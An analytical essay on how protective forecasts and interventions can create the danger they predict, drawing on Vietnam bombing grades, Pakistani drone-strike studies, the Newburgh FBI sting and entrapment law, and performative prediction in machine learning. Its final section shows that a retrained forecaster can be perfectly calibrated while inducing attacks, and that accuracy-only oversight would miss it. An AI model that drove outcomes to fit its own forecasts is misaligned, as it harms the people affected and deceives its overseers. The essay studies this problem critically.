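The gap in bombing persisted, which supports this account. It averaged 4.4 points over all the quarters until the US withdrawal, compared with 5.4 points in the first quarter. The hamlets on either side of the cut-off had started out alike, so the gap should have closed after the first quarter if the extra bombing caused by rounding had no lasting effect. Security had already deteriorated by the end of the first quarter. Average bombing lowered the probability that a hamlet belonged to the more secure of two statistical groups by an estimated 19 points.

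The study documents a loop between a threat-scoring algorithm and the threat it scored, but it doesn't measure the loop gain, which is how strongly each round of the loop feeds the next. Planners may have kept bombing some hamlets out of habit, regardless of their new grades, and a guerrilla squad may outlast the bombing that helped to create it. Either would keep the gap open even if the new scores had no effect.

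Planners would have struggled to tell from the grades alone that bombing was strengthening the insurgency it targeted. A hamlet's drop from B to C looked the same whether insurgents had arrived on their own or air strikes had driven villagers to join them. When heavy firepower failed to end the war as quickly as American commanders had expected, the military establishment argued that firepower worked and that they needed more of it.

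The findings apply mainly to strikes made with limited information. When planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed the place whatever its grade, so those strikes do not affect the estimates. The evidence about the most dangerous places is thin, because only 3% of the hamlets in the sample were near the line between grades D and E, while four-fifths were near the line between A and B or between B and C.

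Dell and Querubin also studied the boundary between a military region run by the US Army and one run by the Marines. The Army relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines placed small units in villages and paid more attention to schools and clinics. Near the boundary, armed Viet Cong were present less often and attacked hamlets less on the Marines' side. The Army and the Marines also differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers, so this comparison isolates the effect of strategy less well than the rounding rule isolates the effect of bombing. It suggests that the amount of threat a guardian creates depends on how it operates, but it can't show whether the Marines did better than no intervention at all.

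### Drone strikes and the wind in Pakistan

Between 2006 and 2016 the United States carried out 420 drone strikes in Pakistan, nearly all of them in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. The economists Mahmood and Jetter used wind as an instrumental variable to estimate how these strikes affected terrorist attacks. Drones fly badly in strong winds, and there were fewer strikes on gusty days. Wind in the tribal areas seems unlikely to affect the number of attacks across Pakistan over the following week except through its effect on the strikes.

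In the 2019 version of their study, Mahmood and Jetter found no relationship between strikes and later attacks when they used an ordinary regression, but found that strikes increased attacks when they used the wind-based method. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023), attributes up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in the period, and more than 3,000 deaths, to the strikes. Drone-related articles in a leading Pakistani newspaper expressed more anger after strikes, but also more positive emotion.

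Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, reran the analysis and reproduced every result. The main finding held when they dropped all the control variables, used different software, or chose the controls with a statistical procedure. It did not hold when they allowed for differences between years.

Wind is a useful instrument only if it predicts strikes well. Researchers often judge this by the F-statistic, which they want to be above 10. It was 19.4 in the main analysis but fell to 1.06 when Haddad and colleagues compared windy and calm days within the same year. The estimated effect of a strike changed from 2.9 extra attacks to 3.7 fewer, with a margin of error wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

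Most of the link between wind and drones apparently came from calmer years having more strikes. In 2013 and 2014, windier days had, if anything, slightly more strikes. Comparing years brings back much of the confounding that the wind was supposed to remove, because 2010 differed from 2015 in many ways besides the weather, including how strong the militant groups were and what the Pakistani army was doing. Mahmood and Jetter had allowed for recent Pakistani operations and a steady trend, but drone strikes rose steeply to a peak in 2010 and then fell. The replication leaves the 19% figure weakly supported, but it doesn't show that the strikes were harmless.

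Saeed and Spagat reached a similar conclusion in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, using different instruments: cloud and rain over North Waziristan, the district with most of the strikes, and the closure of a drone base in November 2011. They estimated that each strike led to at least one additional suicide bombing somewhere in Pakistan within a month, and attributed 27% to 33% of suicide bombings between July 2008 and the end of 2016 to drone strikes.

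Saeed and Spagat's instruments passed the standard strength tests, but most of their strength seems to come from the base closure, which happened only once. Its effect could therefore be confused with the effects of anything else that changed in Pakistan after November 2011. Saeed and Spagat controlled for three Pakistani offensives and for the years 2011 to 2013, but unlike Haddad and colleagues, they did not adjust for every year separately. Their study therefore supports the earlier finding but does not remove the main doubt about it.

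### Evidence that force reduces attacks

In Chechnya, Russian artillery fire seems to have reduced insurgent attacks. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) compared villages shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that were not. Average insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. This result goes against a widely held belief that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive.

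The study depends on the shelling having been close to random. Russian gunners had a policy of firing at irregular intervals without a specific target, and according to Dell and Querubin's summary of Lyall's argument, they were often drunk. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that the fire was truly random. If gunners tended to choose villages that had just had an unusual burst of attacks, attacks there would have fallen somewhat even without the shelling.

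Two studies of drones in Pakistan also found that they reduced violence. Saeed and Spagat, who dispute both studies, report that Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) linked individual strikes to a fall of around 5 percentage points in terrorist incidents. Mir and Moore studied the whole drone programme and concluded that it greatly helped to reduce violence in and around the tribal areas. They attributed three-quarters of the reduction to militants' fear of being hit, which restricted their movements and damaged trust among them.

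Saeed and Spagat object that both studies treat the timing of strikes as unrelated to other causes of violence. Pakistani intelligence officers gave the CIA the names of militants who had carried out attacks in Pakistan, so attacks could lead to strikes. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show whether the studies overestimate or underestimate how much strikes reduced violence. If strikes tended to follow attacks by groups that were still dangerous, the true reduction would be larger than the studies found. It would be smaller if strikes tended to hit militants who were in the middle of reorganising.

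### Can both sets of findings be right?

Part of the disagreement about drones may come from comparing different things. In a made-up example, constant fear of drones cuts terrorist attacks from 30 a week to 20, and each strike provokes one more. A study that compares windy weeks, when there are fewer strikes, with calm ones would find only the extra attack per strike, because militants fear drones in both. A study of the whole programme could find the drop of ten. Both would be correct, and an overseer would want to keep the threat of strikes but carry out fewer of them, if militants would still be afraid.

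The Vietnamese evidence has the same limit. Hamlets just above a cut-off were also in a country under heavy bombing, so their residents had good reason to be afraid too. The comparison measures the effect of additional bombing on a particular hamlet, not how strong the Viet Cong would have been if the US had never bombed South Vietnam.

The studies also looked at different areas. Johnston and Sarbahi, like Mir and Moore, looked for reactions near the strikes. Saeed and Spagat looked across Pakistan and found most of the additional bombings between 100 and 300 kilometres from North Waziristan, so a strike could reduce violence nearby while increasing it in a distant city. Location can't fully explain the different results, though, because Saeed and Spagat also found a small, statistically weak increase within 100 kilometres rather than a decrease.

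Lyall's findings are harder to reconcile with those from Vietnam, because the tactics overlap. The US Army also fired many shells without specific targets, and Dell and Querubin's measure of bombing includes artillery. But Lyall counted attacks, whereas the strongest results from Vietnam concern recruitment and political organisation. Insurgents under fire might gain supporters and still launch fewer attacks for a time. Dell and Querubin followed hamlets until the US withdrawal, so their study was more likely to capture the effects of recruitment than one limited to the immediate aftermath of shelling.

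People may also react differently to foreign forces. Dell and Querubin suggest that civilians may resent deaths caused by a foreign power more than deaths caused by local insurgents, and many Vietnamese saw the Americans as successors to the French colonial rulers. This explanation is only partly convincing, because many Chechens also regarded the Russian army as foreign, even though it was fighting inside Russia's recognised borders. Results also differed between Afghanistan and Iraq, where American-led forces fought in the same decade. Dell and Querubin cite research in which civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgency forces were followed by more insurgent violence in Afghanistan over periods of six weeks to six months, but not in Iraq.

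### Would more accurate strikes break the loop?

If bombing creates insurgents mainly by killing civilians, more accurate bombing should create fewer of them. Half the bombs from a common American bomber in Vietnam landed more than 447 feet from the target, far enough to hit civilians instead of guerrillas. Volunteers for the Viet Cong were more likely than forced recruits to report grievances against the government, including the killing of relatives. Bombing damaged the economy less and more slowly than it damaged security, which also suggests that anger drove people to join the insurgency more than poverty did, although the economic data are poor.

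Although drones are much more accurate, Saeed and Spagat still found a large reaction. Strikes that killed militant leaders produced the largest, at about 2.8 additional suicide bombings each, though this estimate is uncertain. They think retaliation is the most likely reason, since killing a commander does not obviously inspire more recruits than killing anyone else. Rigterink (2021), whose work they describe, compared successful attempts to kill leaders with failed ones and also found more terrorism after the successes. She attributes this to groups splintering and members becoming harder to control after a leader dies. Because she compared strikes with other strikes, her result measures the effect of killing a leader, not the effect of carrying out a strike.

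More accurate strikes would do little to prevent retaliation or splintering, because a drone could hit the right person, kill no civilians, and still leave a group angrier or less disciplined. Few people need to react for this to matter. In a survey in North Waziristan, 71% of respondents did not think drone strikes created new militants and only 8% thought they did. Saeed and Spagat point out that the sample leaned towards tribal elders, officials and other people whom the Taliban targeted. But even if the survey was accurate, one person could carry out a suicide bombing, and suicide bombings in Pakistan killed about 13 people on average.

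## Do police stings find dangerous people or create them?

In a sting, the police secretly give someone the chance to commit a crime and arrest him when he takes it. They have removed an existing threat if he would have found another chance without them, but have induced the crime if he would never otherwise have acted. Inducing the crime is entrapment, although courts use different tests to decide when it has happened.

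The researchers who studied Vietnam had thousands of similar hamlets to compare, but a court in a sting case has only one defendant.

### How an informant-led sting works

*Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing “Homegrown Terrorism”* (Aziz, 2023), a study of American terrorism prosecutions against Muslims, describes the typical target of a terrorism sting as a vulnerable young man who has expressed extremist views on social media. The FBI sends an undercover agent or a civilian informant to befriend him. The new friend claims to have money or terrorist connections and asks what the target wants to do about his grievances.

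From then on, the authorities can supply whatever the target lacks. The informant can suggest a plan if the target has only a vague wish to hurt somebody, bring a fake weapon if he has none, offer to pay him if he is poor, and call him again if he loses interest. The police arrest him once he has done something that would be a serious crime if the weapon worked, such as parking what he believes is a car bomb.

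The more the police contribute to a plot, the weaker the arrest is as evidence of what the suspect would have done alone. The evidence is much stronger against a man who has a plan and a bomb and asks an undercover officer only for a lift than against a man who needed the officer to provide all three.

### The Newburgh plot

On 20 May 2009, FBI agents arrested four men in the Bronx, moments after one of them put three fake bombs into cars outside two synagogues. The missiles they planned to fire at military planes at Stewart Airport in Newburgh, New York, were also fake. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, gave the fullest appellate account of the sting in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)* (2013).

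The informant, Shahed Hussain, had come from Pakistan and received asylum. After a fraud conviction in 2003, he avoided deportation by helping the government investigate someone else, and in 2007 he became a paid FBI informant. By June 2008 he was attending a mosque in Newburgh on the FBI's instructions, posing as a wealthy businessman. The FBI gave him a house with hidden cameras and microphones.

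That month James Cromitie walked up to Hussain in the mosque's car park. Cromitie was 42, had several convictions for petty drug offences, and earned less than $14,000 a year working nights at Walmart. According to Hussain, Cromitie said at this first meeting that he wanted to die like a martyr and to "do something to America". Nobody recorded the conversation. Hussain told Cromitie that military planes were flying arms to Afghanistan and Iraq from a nearby airport.

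The FBI then told Hussain to say he represented Jaish-e-Mohammed, a terrorist group in Pakistan, and Cromitie said he wanted to join. Over the autumn, Cromitie claimed to have bombed a police station and talked about attacking the George Washington Bridge and a synagogue. In December, Hussain suggested they pick a target, and Cromitie named Stewart Airport.

Hussain spent the next eight and a half weeks in Pakistan. When he came back and asked whether Cromitie still wanted to go ahead, Cromitie said he had "just dropped everything" and would have to think about it. The next day Hussain bought him a camera and they photographed the airport. Cromitie sold the camera to a neighbour. The two men had no contact for six weeks after the airport trip, although Hussain kept trying to reach Cromitie.

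On 5 April 2009 Cromitie called Hussain and said he needed to make some money. Hussain replied that he could make him $250,000. During the sting Hussain also offered him a $70,000 barber shop, a BMW and a two-week family holiday in Puerto Rico, among other things. Hussain testified that the FBI had told him to "go a little bit harder on him" and see what Cromitie did. By the end of April Cromitie had three lookouts, each of whom had been offered $5,000, and on 6 May Hussain taught the group to use the fake weapons.

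| Part of the plot | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| A wish to harm America | Cromitie, according to Hussain |
| The synagogues as targets | Apparently Cromitie |
| The missile attack on the airport | The FBI and Hussain, though Cromitie named the airport |
| Bombs and missiles | The FBI |
| Money | Hussain, who promised it |
| Cars and training | The FBI and Hussain |
| The three lookouts | Cromitie and one of the lookouts, David Williams |
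| A working pistol | David Williams |

The bombs posed no danger to the public, but the pistol was real, and Williams bought it after joining the plot. If he would not have bought one otherwise, the sting put a working gun into circulation for a while.

The two breaks in contact are the best available evidence of what Cromitie would have done alone. The plot made no progress during about fourteen weeks without Hussain. But Cromitie also told Hussain that he had assumed everything was "down the drain" once Hussain left, and that he still wanted to do it. Cromitie ended the second break himself, though he was short of money at the time. The breaks suggest that he could not or would not act on his own, but they don't show what he would have done if a real terrorist had befriended him.

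### Why the convictions stood

The jury deliberated for eight days and convicted all four men, and Judge Colleen McMahon gave each of them the mandatory minimum of 25 years. At sentencing she said she had no doubt that "there would have been no crime here except the government instigated it". She also thought that if the government had only watched Cromitie, nothing like the events of 20 May would have happened. She still refused to overturn the verdicts.

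American federal courts use a subjective test of entrapment, which depends on the defendant's state of mind. The defendant must first show that the government induced the crime. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was predisposed to commit it. Before 1932, inducement alone was enough for an entrapment defence to succeed.

The federal appeals court in New York accepts three kinds of evidence of predisposition, which Judge Learned Hand listed in 1933. A defendant may have committed similar crimes before, already formed a design to commit one, or agreed readily when someone suggested it. Cromitie had no record of similar crimes and had taken most of a year to agree, so the case against him depended on whether he already had a design.

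Two of the three appeal judges thought the jury could find that James Cromitie already had a design to commit terrorism before the informant approached him. They ruled that in terrorism cases a design need be only "a rather generalized idea or intent to inflict harm" on American interests. Cromitie's wish to do something to America and die like a martyr was enough, given what he said later.

The third judge, Jacobs (2013), disagreed in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)*, arguing that a generalised idea is close to the opposite of a formed design. Many people have a grievance or an urge to lash out, and most never act on it. Cromitie had said he had wanted to attack America since he was seven, and Jacobs replied that he himself had wanted to be a fireman at that age. In his view, entrapment turns idle thoughts like these into acts, so a court that counts the thought as predisposition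 leaves the entrapment defence without a purpose.

Jacobs also thought Cromitie was too incompetent to be dangerous. Cromitie couldn't assemble the bombs without help, and as the group drove away from the synagogue he realised that he had forgotten to switch one on. This is good evidence that he could not have built a bomb, but weaker evidence that he was harmless, because he could still have helped a more competent plotter by parking a car.

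All three judges rejected the lookouts' entrapment claims because the lookouts had agreed within days. Oddly, Cromitie had a stronger claim because he had hesitated, even though he recruited the lookouts. Nobody knows exactly what he said to persuade them.

McMahon later shortened the men's sentences, though their convictions remain. She ordered the release of the three lookouts in July 2023 and of Cromitie in January 2024, and again harshly criticized the government's part in the plot.

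### Would he have joined, and would anyone have asked?

Predisposition is a claim about what would have happened without the sting, but McMahon and the Second Circuit appeals court considered different alternatives, so both could be right. McMahon concluded that Cromitie would have done nothing if the FBI had merely watched him. The appeals court thought a jury could find that he would have joined if a real terrorist recruiter had approached him.

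For someone who can't mount an attack alone, the chance that he takes part in one is roughly:

chance that a real recruiter finds him × chance that he then joins

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a man has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting a recruiter and, if he meets one, a 1 in 2 chance of joining. The pre-existing threat is then 1 in 200. The subjective test leaves out the chance of meeting a recruiter, so a jury can be certain that he would have joined if recruited and still know almost nothing about how dangerous he was.

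Another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, tried to include the missing factor in *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994). Judge Richard Posner wrote that a predisposed defendant must also be in a position where some criminal would probably have drawn him into the crime if the government had not. A public official is in a position to take bribes and a gun dealer to make illegal sales, but a night worker at Walmart has no obvious way to get anti-aircraft missiles.

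The Second Circuit refused to follow Posner. It reasoned that a man who wants to attack the United States should not escape punishment because he had no way of getting missiles, and that the government doesn't have to wait until a real terrorist supplies them. That is a fair reason to act before an attack, but it doesn't show that a real terrorist was likely to have supplied any.

The chance that someone joins a plot also depends on what the recruiter offers. The sting showed how Cromitie responded to eleven months of attention and a promise of $250,000. A real recruiter might have had less money and given up sooner.

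### Evidence from after the sting began

In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court reviewed a sting that had lasted more than two years. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered magazines with pictures of naked boys when it was still legal to receive them. After the law changed, government agencies sent him letters and surveys from invented organisations. Some of the letters presented buying such material as a stand against censorship. He ordered an illegal magazine, and agents arrested him. The Court threw out the conviction by five votes to four because prosecutors had not proved that he was predisposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him.

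Under *Jacobson*, prosecutors may rely on a defendant's later behaviour only if it was "independent and not the product of the attention" that the government had directed at him. Jacobs pointed out that without this rule, the act that the government induced would always prove that the defendant was predisposed to commit it.

The rule was hard to apply to Cromitie because almost all the evidence of his state of mind dated from after he met Hussain. The majority listed more than a dozen of his later statements and held that they were independent. He had said, unprompted, that he wanted to attack a synagogue while watching news of the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and he had named the bridge and the airport after only a short question. Jacobs saw the same statements as answers to a man who had spent months pressing Cromitie to form a plan.

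The majority's best evidence is a recording in which Cromitie told Hussain, referring to their first meeting, "It wasn't you who was talking to me, I talked to you about it." This matters because the only direct witness to that meeting was Hussain, who depended on the FBI for his income and had given false evidence at the trial. Hussain claimed that "$250,000" was just a code word, which the appeals court thought no reasonable juror could believe. The recording supports his account that Cromitie raised the subject, but it was made more than five months after that meeting, when Cromitie had reasons to impress him.

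Cromitie boasted that he had bombed a police station in 1994, but the court evidently did not take that claim at face value, since it held that he had no history of similar conduct. It was more willing to believe his statements about what he wanted to do.

### Judging the police instead of the suspect

Under an objective test, the main question is whether the police behaved in a way that would lead an ordinary law-abiding person to commit the crime. The defendant's own opinions and history matter much less. Several Supreme Court justices have argued for this kind of approach since the 1930s. They wanted a judge to decide whether the police had fallen below acceptable standards. They never won a majority, but some American states have adopted an objective test.

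Canada's test is also mainly objective. The police may offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime if they reasonably suspect him or are carrying out a genuine inquiry into crime in a particular place. Even then, they may not induce the offence. The judge considers entrapment only after the prosecution has proved guilt, and can stay the case, which stops it without an acquittal.

John Nuttall and Amanda Korody were a poor couple from British Columbia who had recently converted to Islam and had a history of drug addiction. In 2013 they planted pressure-cooker bombs outside the provincial legislature before the Canada Day celebrations. Undercover police had befriended them, steered them away from grandiose schemes they could not have carried out, and made sure the bombs would not explode. A jury found them guilty in 2015. The next year, in *R. v. Nuttall*, Justice Catherine Bruce stayed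 the proceedings because she found that the police had entrapped the couple and abused the court's process. An appeal court upheld the stay in 2018.

Juries convicted in both countries, and both trial judges concluded that the authorities had manufactured the crime. That conclusion ended the case in Canada, but in New York it only established inducement, which the prosecution could still overcome by proving predisposition.

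American defendants can also ask a federal court to throw out a case because of "outrageous government conduct", but this almost never works. The Second Circuit generally requires coercion or a violation of the defendant's person, and says that feigned friendship, cash and coaching are not enough. It could identify only one federal appeals decision that had accepted this argument, by a divided panel in 1978. Judge McMahon said she knew of no other case in which agents had used so many different tactics on one person, but she found no coercion.

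An objective test is easier to apply because a court can examine recordings of what the police did. But it doesn't settle whether the police created the threat. Officers could put improper pressure on a man who was about to attack anyway, and a court might then have to free him. The stay in *Nuttall* was a judgement about the police, so it does not prove that the couple would always have been harmless.

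### What a "yes" proves

The Second Circuit admitted in a footnote that its test, which considers how promptly a man agrees to a crime, cannot distinguish someone who has wanted to commit it for years and was waiting for an opportunity from someone who had never thought of it before. The court suggested that the law relies on juries, as the conscience of the community, to convict those who would probably have said yes to a real criminal.

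How much an informant learns when a man agrees to join a fake plot depends on how hard the informant pushed him. Suppose 1,000 men talk angrily about attacking America, and 10 of them would eventually join a real plot. These numbers are invented.

| | One offer, no money | A year of friendship and a large payment |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous men who agree (out of 10) | 8 | 9 |
| Other men who agree (out of 990) | 5 | 99 |
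| Total arrests | 13 | 108 |
| Share of those arrested who were dangerous | 62% | 8% |

The longer sting would catch one more dangerous man than the shorter one, and 94 more people who would never have attacked anyone. All 108 people it caught would be on tape agreeing to a terrorist attack. The official count of foiled plots would be more than eight times as high, even though there would be no more dangerous men to catch.

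The example also shows why the subjective and objective tests are less separate than they seem. A court that limits how hard the police may push is judging their conduct, but the limit also makes a suspect's "yes" better evidence of predisposition.

### The case for stings

The authorities mainly argue that some people really are willing to join a terrorist attack, and that waiting for them to meet a real terrorist could get many people killed. The Second Circuit thought the FBI would have been derelict if it had not tested Cromitie after hearing about his first conversation with Hussain. It said the people at the airport and the synagogues were fortunate that the first person to approach Cromitie with a plan was a government agent.

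This argument has some force even when the chance of an attack is small. If a plot could kill 200 people, a 1 in 200 chance that a man will join it amounts to one expected death, and no police force should ignore that. But the FBI could have watched Cromitie instead of recruiting him, and McMahon thought that would have been enough. Surveillance is expensive, agents can lose track of a suspect, and it would be very hard to watch everyone who talks as Cromitie did for years. A sting removes the need for surveillance by producing an arrest, whether or not the man would have become dangerous.

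Supporters can also point out that juries usually convict. Aziz counted 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims between 2001 and 2021, at least 290 of which involved a sting. Defendants raised entrapment before or during the trial in 36 cases, and the defence failed every time.

The entrapment defence's thirty-six failures support the authorities less than they appear to. Several of the cases Aziz lists ended in guilty pleas, so no jury ruled on entrapment. Where juries did decide, they applied a test under which extreme statements can count as evidence of predisposition, and such statements are usually what attracted the informant. Juries therefore see defendants whom the FBI selected for saying the kind of thing that defeats the defence.

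### What counts of cases can and cannot show

Jesse Norris and Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk assembled 580 terrorism cases for *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015). Of these, 317, or 55%, involved an informant or undercover agent. They coded the cases for indicators of entrapment, such as whether the government's agent had proposed the crime. The share of stings in the Aziz database is lower, at about 45%, but the two figures measure different things, because an informant who only listens and reports back has not carried out a sting.

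Both counts show that the Newburgh methods were part of a common practice, which is why they deserve attention. The authorities could still be right that some people need no encouragement, since up to 356 of the cases Aziz counted had no sting. But 356 is not a count of independent attackers, because "terrorism-related" is a broad label and some of the prosecutions she discusses were for making false statements.

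Aziz presents her database as a test of the claim that the FBI is manufacturing home-grown terrorism. She argues that stings push people from extreme words to illegal acts, and describes eight of the entrapment cases in detail, several involving defendants who were mentally ill or incompetent. But she says her study does not cover whether these men would have offended if the government had left them alone. Her data can therefore show that agents designed and equipped many plots, but not how many of the defendants would have been harmless without the agents' involvement.

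Coding more indicators would not fully solve this. An analyst can record that an informant proposed the plot and paid for it, but both facts could be equally true whether the target was a harmless boaster or a committed extremist still looking for a bomb. Indicators are most useful for choosing which cases to examine closely. A case is more suspicious if the informant also had to revive the plot after the target dropped it than if he only supplied a fake weapon.

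The databases also contain only people whom prosecutors charged. If informants approached 300 people and 290 agreed, extremists willing to attack might be common, or the informants might be very persuasive. If they approached 30,000 and 290 agreed, most people refused. Researchers would need to know how many people refused, what the informants had offered them, and what they did afterwards. Those who refused and never attacked anyone would be especially informative, although the police might have kept watching them. Case counts also can't show whether stings have the benefit of making real terrorists afraid to recruit.

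### Who gains from an arrest

A sting feeds the loop described at the start only if the arrests bring the guardian more latitude. Aziz documents part of this connection, citing official announcements that praised agents and prosecutors for terrorism cases or gave them awards. She argues that the authorities measure success by how many Muslim men they jail rather than by how many real plots they prevent. Informants have their own incentives. Hussain first worked for the government to avoid deportation and later for pay, so he had more to lose if a suspect refused to join a plot than if the suspect agreed.

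Awards show that individuals can benefit from making cases, but not that sting arrests led Congress to increase the FBI's budget or powers, or that officials counted those arrests as evidence of a growing threat. That part of the loop is plausible but needs separate evidence, such as a budget request that cites foiled plots without separating stings from plots that began without an informant.

### Proposals for reform

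Aziz proposes that Congress write an objective test of entrapment into federal law. Her main concern is that prosecutors can now use lawful religious and political speech to prove that someone was predisposed to terrorism. Under an objective test, they could no longer use a defendant's opinions to excuse the informant's conduct. But courts would sometimes have to release a dangerous person because officers had pushed too hard. In the invented example above, a ban on the heavier methods would leave one more dangerous man free and keep 94 others out of prison. People could reasonably disagree about whether that would be worthwhile, particularly if the one man might kill dozens.

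Jacobs's narrower reading of "design" would keep the subjective test but require evidence that the defendant had formed a plan before the informant arrived. This would protect people who only talk, but also real recruits who had not yet made plans. The majority doubted that people ready to join groups like al-Qaeda usually have specific targets in mind. Posner's test would instead require some reason to think that a real criminal would have found the defendant. It fits bribery and drug dealing better than terrorism, because a terrorist recruiter may be looking for someone with no useful position.

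Courts could also compare the informant's offer with what a real criminal would have paid. The Second Circuit endorsed this comparison in principle when it considered whether an offer of $250,000 was outrageous, giving the example of an agent who offers the price of a contract killing for a small amount of marijuana. But it placed the burden of proof on the defendants, and rejected their argument partly because they had presented no evidence of the going rate for leading a missile attack. Prosecutors would be better able to supply that evidence, because they have access to the FBI's files on real terrorist recruitment.

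## When does a forecast of danger make the danger more likely?

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts once people act on it. If a guardian forecasts an attack and sends armed patrols, and the patrols anger enough people to provoke one, the forecast has helped to cause the attack. The FBI's suspicion of James Cromitie brought about its own confirmation in much the same way, by leading to a sting in which he planted what he thought were bombs.

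The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an action instead of describing one, as when a person says "I promise". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning with the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that she is likely to default. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so she becomes more likely to default.

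According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecast will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it, but they did not show how to find it. Even a correct forecast is not necessarily a good one to issue, which matters a great deal when the forecast is about danger.

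### What retraining does

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's forecasts have no effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their notation, θ stands for the model's settings, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A single case is z, such as a borrower's finances together with whether she defaulted. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people use the model with settings θ, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or the size of the model's error on one case. The performative risk is then:

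PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

"Risk" here means average error, not danger. The settings θ appear twice because they affect both the forecasts and the cases.

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings have a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the cases that its own use would produce. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if no other settings would have a lower average loss on cases drawn from D(θ*), the distribution of cases that arises when that model is in use. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to check. An auditor needs only the records collected while the model was in use, whereas checking optimality would require knowing what would have happened under every other model.

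Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the best model to those data, deploy that one, and so on. A stable model is one that retraining would leave unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the distribution of cases can move when the settings change by one unit. A high γ means the loss curves steeply upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the cases change. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If ε is too large, or the loss lacks either property, retraining may never settle.

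### A guardian that forecasts attacks

In a hypothetical example, a guardian forecasts the probability p of an attack on a town every month and patrols more heavily when the forecast is higher. The patrols create more danger than they remove, so the true chance of an attack is 0.1 + 0.6p. With a forecast of zero, there are no patrols and the chance is 0.10.

The guardian starts with records from before the patrols, when attacks came in 10% of months, so it forecasts 0.10. It patrols accordingly, and the chance of attack rises to 0.16. Anyone reading the new records would think the guardian had underestimated the danger. It retrains and forecasts 0.16, which raises the chance to 0.196. The next forecasts are 0.196 and about 0.218, and they level off at 0.25, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

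Suppose the loss is the squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 if there is an attack and 0 if there isn't. Then β and γ are both 2, and retraining converges if ε is below 1. In this town ε is the loop gain, 0.6, so retraining converges to the stable forecast from the earlier formula, 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

At 0.25 the guardian is perfectly calibrated, meaning that attacks happen as often as it predicts. An auditor who compares forecasts with outcomes will find nothing wrong, even though 60% of the attacks are induced threats.

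A wrong forecast can have a smaller average squared error than the stable one. If the forecast is p and the true chance of an attack is q, the average squared error is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and the second from the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The stable forecast of 0.25 matches the true chance, so its error of 0.1875 comes entirely from the first term. A forecast of zero is wrong, since attacks still come in one month out of ten, but its error is only 0.10 because attacks are rarer without patrols and therefore easier to predict.

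### When accuracy favours danger

In that town, the most accurate forecast is also the safest, partly by luck. The table shows the same guardian in towns with a higher base risk, which is the chance of an attack when the forecast is zero.

| Base risk | Forecast | Resulting chance of attack | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 (stable) | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
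| 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 (stable) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With a base risk of 0.3, the guardian gets its lowest error by forecasting an attack with certainty every month, which makes attacks happen in nine months out of ten. Squared error is low whenever the outcome is nearly certain, whether that outcome is peace or violence. When the base risk is above 0.2, the guardian can bring about near-certain violence more easily than near-certain peace.

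Retraining stops at a forecast of 0.75, so it wouldn't lead the guardian to forecast 1. But if a developer tried several forecasting models in similar towns and kept the one with the lowest error, they would choose the model that made attacks almost certain, even if nobody involved wanted attacks. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would be satisfied with that model, though one who also looked at the number of attacks would probably notice that something was wrong. Whether an AI system might learn to seek this result for itself is a separate question.

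The best forecast here is 0 or 1 only because the guardian has so much influence. If raising the forecast from 0 to 1 added less than 0.5 to the chance of attack, a forecast in between could have the lowest error.

### Stable forecasts with the largest error

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any available model. The paper compares such a model to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears only agreement and can't tell whether his ideas would seem reasonable anywhere else. In the middle town in the table, for example, the stable forecast is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, and every other forecast from 0 to 1 would have a lower error.

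Retraining may converge to the worst model once ε is above γ/(2β), and it still converges reliably as long as ε is below γ/β. For squared error, the range between these two values is 0.5 to 1, which includes the guardian with an ε of 0.6.

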